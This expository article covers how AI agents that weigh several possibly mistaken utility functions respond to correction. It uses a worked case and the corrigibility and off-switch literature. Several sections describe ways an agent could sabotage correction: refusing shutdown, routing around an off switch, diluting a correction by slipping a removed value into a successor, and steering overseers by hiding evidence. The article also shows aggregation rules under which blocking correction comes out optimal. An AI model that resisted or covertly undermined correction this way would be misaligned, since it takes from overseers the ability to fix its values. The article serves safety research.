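# Acting on several possibly mistaken utility functions: resistance to correction and the rules for combining them

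## Candidate utility functions, their errors, and what counts as a correction

An artificial agent that acts on a utility function, a numerical scoring of outcomes, pursues whatever that function scores highest, even if its designers wrote the function down incorrectly. Designers who are unsure which function expresses what they want can give the agent several and have it treat each one as possibly correct. They may later find out that one is wrong and try to remove it. Whether the agent lets them depends largely on how it turns several functions into a single choice. AI safety researchers have studied both how to combine utility functions and how an agent responds to people who want to change it, though often separately.

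### What the numbers in a utility function mean

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent rarely knows what its acts will lead to, it compares them by expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the act produces it, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the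 outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

A utility function's unit and zero point do not affect how it ranks acts. Because probabilities sum to one, replacing U with x·U + y, for any positive x and any y, changes every act's expected utility from EU to x·EU + y. The ranking therefore stays the same. For example, doubling the first set of umbrella utilities and adding 3 gives expected utilities of 13 for taking the umbrella and 11 for leaving it, so taking it is still better.

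This freedom causes problems only when there is more than one utility function. Nothing in the theory makes a utility of 10 on Alice's scale equal to a utility of 10 on Bob's, and the same is true of two functions inside one agent. Anyone who wants to add or compare them must first choose a unit and a zero for each. *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, uses the term *representative* for one numerical version of a utility function, with its unit and zero fixed.

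The choice of which utility function represents a preference can determine how an agent treats its shutdown button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) joins a function for the agent's ordinary task, which applies until somebody presses the button, to one that rewards shutting down, which applies afterwards. Within the second function, any reward for shutting down that exceeds the reward for carrying on encodes the same preference, but the size of that reward changes how the joined agent behaves. If the reward is too low, the agent will accept some loss to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will accept some loss to get them to press it.

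### Candidates, and the case where none is right

The *candidate set* consists of the utility functions that the agent treats as possibly correct. The agent may assign each candidate a *credence*, which is the agent's probability that the candidate is the correct one, though some ways of choosing don't use credences. An *aggregation rule* combines the evaluations from all the candidates into a choice of one policy, which is a complete plan of action.

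An *erroneous candidate* is a utility function in the set that does not express what the designers want. If the correct function is also in the set, it can counteract the erroneous one, to a degree that depends on the aggregation rule. *Omitted truth* is worse, because the correct function is not in the set. Evidence can then shift the agent's credence only among wrong functions.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an agent knows a human's reward function except for one parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is truly worth 2 − 52θ to the human, so either 2 or −50, and the alternative is worth 1. In a tenth of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the agent value the first action at 2 + 52θ instead. The agent is then uncertain whether the action is worth 2 or 54, but it never considers −50. Since 2 and 54 both exceed 1,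 it takes the action whatever the human recommends.

Soares and colleagues describe a similar failure informally. Programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but leave it unsure what produces satisfaction, expecting to steer it by voicing their displeasure. The agent would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. It would probably also resist being switched off by people who object to the drugging, because it is uncertain only about how to produce satisfaction, not about whether satisfaction was the right target.

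### A fault in one part of a set of values

*Value Stability and Aggregation* (jimrandomh, 2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, is an early statement of the aggregation problem. It opens with an agent that adds up happiness minus pain over every person and every moment. A monster then appears, modelled on the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", that enjoys eating people so intensely that its pleasure outweighs everything its victims lose, so the sum favours feeding it. jimrandomh attributes the problem to addition, which lets one term with enormous values outweigh all the others.

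jimrandomh then argues more generally that human values are too complex to specify in one go, so designers will split them into "value fragments" (by kind of preference, possible outcome, person or moment), specify each, and recombine them. Designers will almost certainly get some fragments wrong. jimrandomh therefore asks for a way to recombine the fragments so that no single bug can cause a catastrophe, and sorts the possible bugs into five types. The definitions below follow the post, but some of the examples do not come from it.

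| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent forgets a fragment or wrongly deems it inapplicable | Concern about poverty drops out, and the agent buys knowledge at the expense of the poor |
| Insertion | A spurious fragment enters | The agent protects the interests of a person who does not exist |
| Divergence | A fragment takes far larger values than anyone expected, perhaps infinite ones | The utility monster |
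| Noise | Each estimate carries a random error | Two equally good plans score 9.7 and 10.4, and the agent favours the second |
| Scaling | A value applies a very different number of times than its designers had in mind | A score per person, designed for one town, meets a trillion copies of one mind |

Several readers were unconvinced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-author of *Corrigibility*, replied that the happiness-maximiser is stable, because it does what its own function recommends, and that the result is bad only by human standards. jimrandomh answered that "stability" here meant stability under local errors, and that a bug or a stray cosmic ray could make the agent treat an ordinary person as a monster. That seems right, and calling the property "robustness", as another commenter suggested, would have avoided the disagreement. Wei Dai's objection is harder to answer. He argued that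 choosing an approximation that resists errors requires knowing either the true function or how likely the various errors are, and the post gives neither. It lists what can go wrong but not how often, and it leaves the choice of rule open apart from a tentative look at giving each moral rule a veto.

The five types of error also apply to candidate sets, except that each candidate is a rival account of everything people value, rather than a fragment covering part of it. Insertion therefore adds an erroneous candidate. Deletion omits the truth if the forgotten function is the correct one. Divergence may occur without a bug, because the choice of unit alone can make a candidate's numbers huge.

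### Correction, and ways to sabotage it

jimrandomh's post concerns what a fault does while it stays in place. It does not consider people who come back to remove it. A *correction*, in the sense used from here on, is a change by the people responsible that removes an erroneous candidate from what the agent, or its successor, pursues. Switching the agent off can be a step towards one: as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, people can alter an agent while it is off.

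An agent that accepts such changes is called *corrigible*. Soares and colleagues apply the term to a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Their wording does not require the creators to be right, so it also covers the removal of a candidate that was correct. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) narrows the idea to changes that people request through designated channels.

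Agents have a default reason to resist correction. Suppose an agent maximises U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different function, U*. Switching to U* would lead to outcomes that score poorly by U, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the switch. Learning that U was a mistake doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent evaluates that discovery by U too. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports three conditions for this argument. The agent must judge future scenarios by its current function, it must be able to predict how a modification would affect its later behaviour, and the function itself must not endorse modification. Hudson observes that many partly learned goals already give an AI an incentive to avoid further updates. The same argument applies to an agent with several candidate functions, with its aggregate score in place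 of U, unless its aggregation rule happens to favour the change.

*Sabotage of correction* is any act by which the agent prevents, delays, undoes, dilutes or steers a correction. These acts leave different visible evidence, and a safeguard against one may not work against another.

The plainest form of resistance to correction is refusing an order to stop. Carey adds a shutdown option to the sign-error game, and the faulty agent ignores the instruction because it expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping.

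Preventing an order means acting earlier so that it never arrives or has no effect. In a second version of the game, Carey hard-codes obedience, which lets the human secure an expected reward of 0.9. He then adds a path around the one state in which the button works. The faulty agent takes that path and the human again faces an expected loss, although the agent has not disobeyed any shutdown order it could have carried out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore separates the demand that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests from the demand that they shut down. It also drops an older requirement that agents never cause such requests, because an agent whose own actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage them.

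Dilution lets the correction go ahead but preserves part of the erroneous candidate, for instance in a successor or a copy. Everitt and colleagues note that when people shut an agent down, the subagents it has created "may not get the message". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a requirement that any subagents or successors also respect shutdown commands, and Soares and colleagues have a similar one. A successor can meet this requirement and still dilute a correction, by obeying every shutdown command while spending part of its effort on a goal that people thought they had removed.

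In steering, the agent leaves people free to correct it but influences what they believe needs correcting, for example by hiding evidence against the erroneous candidate or persuading them that the fault lies in a different one. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties would stop this. An agent that maximises U while its programmers want U* benefits if they believe the two are the same. Penalising deception would lead the agent to look for ways to produce that belief that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception.

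### A running case

The following case is adapted from a comment on *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai*, which calls the problem "Ensemble Stability". One function in an agent's set is erroneous. The agent predicts that people will realise this and build a different AI without that function, so it has an incentive to prevent that AI's creation or to modify that AI to include the erroneous value. The names and numbers below are invented for illustration.

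The agent has three candidate utility functions, v1, v2 and v3. It does not know that v3 is erroneous, but it foresees that the people responsible will come to regard v3 as a mistake and build a successor that serves only v1 and v2. The agent can choose among five policies, and each entry gives the expected utility of one policy according to one candidate.

| Policy | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
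| A: allow the correction and help | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B: block it and serve all three | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: let it proceed, but slip some of v3 into the successor | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| S: shut down at once | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| E: serve v3 alone | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Under A, the people drop v3 and the agent helps them with the successor. This is the best available result for v1 and v2. Nobody pursues v3 any longer, so it scores zero.

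Under S the agent switches itself off. The people still build their successor, but without help, and v1 and v2 are 6 each. The agent's honest assistance therefore raises v1 and v2 by 2 units each. v3 is the same whether the agent helps or shuts down.

B is outright prevention, so no successor appears and the agent goes on dividing its effort among all three candidates. Compared with A, v3 gains 5 units, while v1 and v2 lose 3 each, which leaves each of them one unit below what it would have had if the agent had simply switched off.

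In C, which is dilution, the successor exists and the people believe that v3 is gone, but a little of it has survived. Part of the successor's effort goes to v3, so v1 and v2 each score one and a half units lower than under A. Both still score slightly higher than under S, because the agent has helped with the rest of the work. An observer who looked only at the scores for v1 and v2 could mistake C for a somewhat clumsy version of A.

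E abandons v1 and v2 altogether. It also requires the agent to keep the successor from taking over, since a successor that ignored v3 would undo the policy.

The table has no row for steering because what the people will conclude about v3 is taken as given. Whether v1 or v2 is closer to the truth is left open, but it makes no difference in this case because the two agree on every policy. Changing v3's units by multiplying its whole column by ten would not change how v3 ranks the five policies or the lotteries among them (a lottery is a policy that picks among other policies with fixed probabilities). But it could change which policy an aggregation rule chooses if the rule compares numbers across columns.

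## Weighting the candidates by probability

An agent that does not know which of its candidate utility functions is correct can treat this like any other uncertainty. For each policy, it multiplies the expected utility under each candidate by its credence in that candidate and adds the products, then picks the policy with the highest total. This rule is called the *probability-weighted sum*.

Engineers routinely use sums of the same form, though their weights seldom represent credences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose planner combines safety, comfort, progress and energy efficiency into one number and picks the trajectory that scores best. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result expresses a defensible ethical judgement.

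### Several candidates become one function

Suppose the agent cannot learn anything that bears on which candidate is correct. Its uncertainty then makes no difference to what it does. To see why, call its credences p1, p2 and p3 and define a new function:

V = p1·v1 + p2·v2 + p3·v3

V gives each outcome the weighted sum of its three scores. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so V's expected value under any policy equals the weighted sum of the candidates' expected utilities. An agent certain that its goal was V would therefore make the same choices as one that weights v1, v2 and v3 by probability. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states this result for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. Replacing a distribution over reward functions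 with its average does not change the agent's behaviour, provided the agent cannot learn more about its reward.

The default reason to resist correction therefore applies to V just as it would to a single known goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyze a robot with an off switch under these conditions. The robot can take an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and let the human decide. Suppose it models the human as a chance event that permits the action with a fixed probability q, whatever the action is worth. Letting the human decide then has an expected utility of q·U, while deciding for itself yields the larger of U and 0. If U is 10 and q is 0.9, letting the human decide lowers the robot's expected utility from 10 to 9. The two options are equal only if U is zero or the human is certain to do what the robot would have done anyway.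 This result changes once the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about U.

### When the sum favours the correction

Whether V favours a correction depends on the credences. In the running case, let p be the credence in v3. The remaining 1 − p is split between v1 and v2, and the split does not matter because they agree on every policy.

| Policy | Weighted sum | p = 0.2 | p = 1/3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
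|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: allow and help | 8(1 − p) | 6.4 | 5.33 | 4 | 2.4 |
| B: block | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: dilute | 6.5 − 5.5p | 5.4 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 2.65 |
| S: shut down | 6(1 − p) | 4.8 | 4 | 3 | 1.8 |
| E: serve v3 alone | 8p | 1.6 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.6 |

The agent allows the correction when p is below 0.375, blocks it when p is between 0.375 and 0.625, and serves v3 alone when p is above 0.625. Compared with blocking, allowing the correction gains 3 units under v1 and v2 and loses 5 under v3. Its expected advantage is therefore 3(1 − p) − 5p, which is positive only when p is below 0.375. The agent predicts that people will come to regard v3 as a mistake, but as long as it does not treat their view as evidence, the prediction does not change p.

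The agent never shuts down, since A is at least as good as S for every candidate. It never dilutes either, because a mixture of allowing and blocking does better. Choosing A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 gives v1 and v2 7.4 each and v3 1, whereas C gives 6.5, 6.5 and 1. But adding up the candidates doesn't rule out dilution in general. The agent avoids it here because dilution lowers v1 and v2 so much in the running case. If the agent could put the same amount of v3 into the successor while lowering v1 and v2 by only 0.2, to 7.8, dilution would be its best policy for any p between about 0.17 and 0.41.

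### The argument for adding

In the comments on jimrandomh's post, Will_Sawin argued that if the parts and the whole are all expected-utility functions, linear weighting is the only reasonable way to combine them. With any other rule, the whole will differ from its parts on which lotteries rank best.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem of this kind about combining the preferences of a society's members. The argument assumes that the agent's overall score for a policy is some function F of the candidates' expected utilities. For a lottery between two policies, each candidate's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its expected utilities for the two policies. If the agent also obeys expected utility theory, its overall score for the lottery must be the average of its overall scores for the two policies, with the same weights. F must therefore preserve these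 averages for every pair of policies and every probability, and only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, does that.

A rule that adds the square roots of the candidates' utilities, rather than the utilities themselves, can lead the agent to choose a policy that is worse under every candidate. Suppose one policy yields a certain utility of 4 under every candidate, while another yields 0 or 9 under every candidate, with equal probability. The gamble has a higher expected utility under every candidate, at 4.5. But the square root of 4 is 2, and the average of the square roots of 0 and 9 is 1.5, so the agent chooses the certain 4.

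jimrandomh conceded that linear aggregation has one advantage no other rule can have, which is resistance to Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. jimrandomh thought that limiting the damage from bugs might matter more, and suggested keeping utility linear within a narrow range and switching to another rule, or asking people, outside it. One commenter replied that giving up resistance to Dutch books amounts to having no preferences.

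The theorem determines the form of the rule but not the weights. It does not require the weights to be credences, and it does not supply a common unit for the candidate utility functions.

### How one candidate can take over

jimrandomh's answer to Will_Sawin relied on the fact that utility functions have no common unit. jimrandomh accepted that disagreement about lotteries is a problem, but considered it a smaller one than letting a single broken utility function dominate the combination by rescaling itself.

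Multiplying v3's column by 10 leaves v3's own rankings unchanged, but the agent now allows the correction only while p is below about 0.057, and it serves v3 alone once p exceeds about 0.143. With equal credences, E scores 26.7, B scores 20 and A scores 5.3, so an agent that would have helped with the correction before the change now abandons v1 and v2 entirely.

Under the weighted sum, multiplying a candidate's utilities by any positive factor affects the choice exactly as multiplying its odds by that factor would. With equal credences, the odds on v3 are 1 to 2, so multiplying its utilities by ten has the same effect as raising those odds to 5 to 1, a credence of five sixths. An increase of just over 20 per cent in v3's utilities is enough to switch the agent with equal credences from allowing the correction to blocking it. Careful work on the credences is therefore of little use unless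 someone has also justified the scale of each candidate's utilities.

Will_Sawin proposed adjusting the candidates' scores before adding them. If candidates sometimes break, a very large score is more likely than a moderate one to come from a fault. The agent should therefore replace each calculated score with the true utility it expects given that score. The adjusted score would be close to the original when the original is small and much closer to zero when the original is large, a pattern Will_Sawin called an S-curve. Large scores would also be a reason to investigate before acting.

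A crude version of this adjustment caps every score at 10. Suppose it is applied to the running case with v3 multiplied by 10, equal credences, and a single certain outcome for each policy. E then falls to 3.33, so the agent no longer serves v3 alone. But A scores 5.33, B scores 6.67 and C scores 7.67, so the agent chooses C, the dilution policy. The cap makes a small amount of v3 worth as much as a large amount, and C provides a small amount with the least loss on the other candidates. A better estimate of the curve might avoid this, but it would require knowing how often candidates break and in what way, which Wei Dai found missing from the original post.

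### Expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should act. Theories take the place of candidates, and *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory, takes the place of utility. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that when theories share a scale, people should maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the probability-weighted sum. Their argument gives a reason to use credences as the weights, which the linearity theorem does not.

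Their main reason is that moral uncertainty does not seem to differ in any relevant way from other uncertainty. Someone who has not worked out the 1,000th digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth. Or suppose Sophie is sure she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be extremely important for her to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which seems bizarre.

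*Moral Uncertainty* also argues against simpler rules, such as following the theory with the highest credence. That rule makes the choice depend on how finely theories are divided. If people split a theory with a credence of 60 per cent into two versions with 30 per cent each, a rival with 40 per cent wins. Similarly, in the running case, v1 and v2 agree on everything and have a combined credence of 0.6 (0.3 each), but the rule selects E because v3 has a credence of 0.4.

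Another rule is to choose the option most likely to be right. With those same credences it selects A, whereas the weighted sum selects B, by 5 to 4.8, so here the simpler rule is more favorable to correction. The objection to it is that it ignores stakes. In one of the book's examples, Susan is evenly split on whether chimpanzees' welfare matters morally. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third option has no chance of being right, but it seems the sensible way to hedge.

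B is a similar hedge for an agent facing correction. No candidate utility function ranks it first, but each gives it some value. The reasoning that leads Susan to choose the middle option also leads the agent to choose B once p exceeds 0.375. Anyone who finds hedging attractive in ethics may therefore need another reason to reject it here, such as the value of the people's own judgement about v3.

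### Finding a common scale

All of this assumes that the theories share a scale. A natural way to find one is to take a judgement on which they agree and set the values they assign to it equal. *Moral Uncertainty* shows that this can give different exchange rates in different cases. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for example by adding up the square root of each person's well-being. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. The theories agree that saving both women is twice as good as saving one. If each has lived 16 years, saving one more person is worth 9 units under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If each has lived 64 years, the prioritarian value drops to about 0.5, and the exchange rate nearly doubles.

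Some candidate utility functions do not have this problem. In Carey's sign-error game, the possible reward functions differ in one parameter and are measured in the same units, but rival accounts of everything people value have no shared unit.

Wang questions whether a common scale always exists. A single reward function requires *completeness*, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Wang's counterexample is the student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. He found neither option better, but they were not equally good either, because slightly improving one would not have settled the choice. A weighted sum hides such cases because it always produces a ranking. An alternative is to discard an option only if another does better under at least one candidate and worse under none. In the running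 case, this removes S and leaves A, B, C and E, so it does not settle whether to allow the correction.

### Range, variance and equal say

If no true exchange rate exists, the agent can still adopt one by convention. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed *range normalisation*, which rescales the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. He compared it to counting every vote equally, however strongly the voters feel. Range normalisation undoes any multiplication of v3's column and leaves the original running case unchanged, since all three candidates already run from 0 to 8.

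Andrew Sepielli, another philosopher, objected that equalising the distance from the best option to the mean would be just as reasonable. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar point with a rule that in effect equalises the distance from the mean to the worst. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, adds three further methods and tentatively prefers *variance normalisation*. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Applied to the five policies of the running case, with each policy counted once, the six methods give these results:

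| Method | What it makes equal | Agent allows the correction while p is below | Choice with equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best minus worst | 0.375 | A |
| Max-mean | Best minus mean | 0.518 | A |
| Mean-min | Mean minus worst | 0.248 | B |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 0.412 | A |
| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two options | 0.419 | A |
| Deviation from the median | Average distance from the median | 0.451 | A |

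With variance normalisation, the agent divides each function's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is about 2.73 for v1 and v2 and about 3.19 for v3. With equal credences, A's rescaled scores add up to about 5.87 and B's to about 5.23, so the agent allows the correction.

Mean-min gives the opposite result because most policies score well by v1 and v2 and badly by v3. The mean of v3 is therefore close to its minimum, so making the distance from mean to minimum equal for all three functions enlarges v3's unit. Max-mean has the reverse effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods because they treat a theory and its mirror image differently, and so conflict with the idea that theories with equal credence should have *equal say*.

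Their objection to range normalisation concerns theories that sort almost everything into two groups. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and the rest in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. After range normalisation, a lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. She should then refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family, and even if her credence in the absolutist theory were a millionth of one per cent.

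An erroneous candidate can gain influence in the same way. Suppose v3 gives B a score of 8 instead of 5, so that blocking the correction gets v3's highest score. The agent then starts to block at a credence of 0.273 with range normalisation and 0.342 with variance normalisation. The second threshold is higher because variance normalisation scales down a candidate's scores when they cluster at the extremes.

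Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two arguments for normalising by variance. In the first, they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from those of a theory that rates all options equally and so never affects a decision. Under ordinary geometric distance, making these distances equal makes the variances equal. Other definitions of distance lead to normalising by range or by deviation from the median, so the argument narrows the choice of method without singling out variance.

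The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. It considers how much the agent's decisions improve, by a theory's own standard, when that theory gains a tiny amount of credence. The chance that the extra credence reverses a choice between two options is proportional to the gap between their utilities on that theory, and a reversal improves the decision by the same gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. Counting only the chance of a reversal leads to the mean absolute difference instead. The second argument seems better than the first because it starts from what influence over a decision is worth.

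Giving the candidates equal influence is a problem if the correct one really assigns far higher stakes to the choice than the others do, because normalisation then reduces its influence along with that of the broken ones. *Moral Uncertainty* avoids this objection by normalising by variance only where there is no true comparison between the candidates to distort.

### Dependence on the list of options

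Every method in the table depends on which policies the agent compares. If p is 0.45 in the running case, the agent blocks the correction under both range and variance normalisation. If E is removed, which the agent would not have chosen anyway, v1's range falls from 8 to 3 and v3's from 8 to 5. Range normalisation then enlarges v1 relative to v3, and the agent allows the correction. The same reversal occurs with variance normalisation. Developers who tested the agent where E was impossible would see it cooperate, and might not expect it to block the correction where E is possible.

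*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post on joint work with the same three philosophers, reports that every method that respects unanimous preferences has this weakness unless one utility function acts as a dictator. The post finds that range normalisation otherwise behaves better than its rivals. Listing the same policy twice does not change a candidate's best or worst score, but it can change the mean and the variance. If p is 0.4 and the list counts A as five equally good ways of helping, an agent using variance normalisation switches from allowing the correction to blocking it.

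*Moral Uncertainty* answers the duplication problem by giving each option a size, so that dividing an option also divides its size and leaves the variance unchanged. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises a related difficulty. If the agent learns an irrelevant fact before acting, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal, its policies can specify a separate action for each colour. This changes the variance even though the colour is irrelevant under every candidate. It does not change the range or the mean.

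A commenter on that post objected that range normalisation lets "extremely counterfactual counterfactuals" govern behaviour, and suggested giving a dollar the same value on every theory. The commenter then noticed that if a theory assigns more value to each dollar as it receives fewer, equalising the value of a dollar reduces that theory's weight, so it receives still fewer dollars, until it receives none.

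Researchers disagree about whether to normalise over the options at hand or over every option the agent might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the wider set, partly because normalising each decision separately can produce cycles. In their example, the agent has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories. From best to worst, the first theory ranks the options Z, Y, X, the second ranks them X, Z, Y, and the third ranks them Y, X, Z. When only two options are available, every method favours the one with more credence behind it. The agent therefore chooses Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, which is a cycle.

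*Moral Uncertainty*, which shares two authors with that article, leans toward the narrower method instead. It argues that only this method is usable, because nobody can say where an option falls among all conceivable options, though its authors say they are not confident.

The wider set may be more practical for an artificial agent, because designers could fix a sample of situations in advance and calculate the units once. Adding or removing E in a particular decision would then no longer change the exchange rate between v1 and v3. The agent would use the same V in every decision, so the credence in v3 above which it blocks a given correction would also stay the same.

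## When being corrected is evidence about the right values

If an agent's credences are fixed, predicting that people will remove v3 doesn't make the agent any less confident in v3. But people usually have reasons for a correction, and those reasons may bear on which candidate is right. An agent that takes this into account may let people correct it because it expects them to know something it doesn't.

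### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this possibility in the full version of their *off-switch game*. The robot can again act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow the action or press the off switch. The human now knows U, the action's worth, and bases the decision on it, whereas before the decision was a chance event. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but has only a probability distribution over U.

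Suppose the robot believes the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected utility of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off has 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot would act if it were alone, but it does better by giving the human a chance to stop it.

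Theorem 1 generalises this result. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

This equals the smaller of two quantities:

- E[−U·(1 − π(U))], the advantage over acting at once, which comes from the actions that the human stops
- E[U·π(U)], the advantage over switching off, which comes from the actions that the human allows

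A rational human stops an action exactly when U is negative, so neither quantity can be negative and waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative U, both quantities are above zero and waiting is strictly best. In the example they are 6 and 7, so Δ is 6.

The argument holds even when the robot is very confident. If the action is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −20 otherwise, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9. This advantage of 0.2 is small enough that a minor inconvenience could outweigh it. If the robot's belief about the action's value is normally distributed, the advantage grows with the variance and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. With a mean of 1, waiting for a rational human adds about 0.08 if the standard deviation is 1 and about 3.5 if it is 10.

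### When the human makes mistakes

A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human. According to Corollary 1, waiting is then optimal if and only if the human is rational. Even a small chance that the human will mistakenly stop a good action makes acting at once better than waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about its goal of driving there safely. The toddler could hardly understand a fault in its driving or respond to one sensibly, so giving the child a working off switch would be reckless.

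To study less extreme cases, they use a *noisily rational* human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is rational, and as β grows the decision approaches a coin flip. For any positive β, mistakes are most common when little is at stake. In the example with payoffs of 10 and −20, a human with β = 10 allows the good action 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4, while acting is worth 1. The robot prefers to act only when β reaches about 95, at which point the human allows the good action 53 per cent of the time and the bad one 45 per cent.

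Theorem 2 separates the effects of uncertainty and human error. If the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and the slope π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises. The term |μ|·Pr(C) is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The term σ²·E[π′(U)] is what it gains because the human's decision depends on U. For the car and the toddler, σ² is small and π′ is close to zero, so the loss is larger than the gain.

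Designers could try to make a robot defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this by simulating a designer whose robot gets a noisy signal of an unknown customer's preference. The robot produces the most value when the variance of its belief matches that of the correct Bayesian belief. More uncertainty than that makes the robot more willing to wait, but also worse at picking an action worth proposing. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

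### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to a result in decision theory that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Good's theorem* states that making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility, and raises it if the observation might change the choice. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) identifies another early version in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

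The proof compares two orders of calculation. For each possible observation k and each act j, let g(k, j) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j given k. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all observations, so it gets the largest sum, max_j Σ_k g(k, j). An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each observation, so it gets the sum of the largest terms, Σ_k max_j g(k, j). This cannot be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same act every time. With a rational human, the off-switch example gives:

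| | Human allows | Human stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 7 | −6 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each answer | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Good's theorem depends on several assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". One assumption is that the observation doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this assumption with a film in which Costello must keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but says he lit it earlier to check that it was dry. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation and then choose the best act. Conditionalisation means adopting the probabilities it already held conditional on what it has now learned. For example, a prisoner has reason not to look if he expects a captor to make him draw the opposite conclusion from whatever he sees.

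*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists *act-state independence* among the requirements, meaning that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states they depend on. The guarantee can fail in games without this independence. An agent may likewise be able to influence what people conclude when they decide on a correction, so those people are not a fixed part of the environment.

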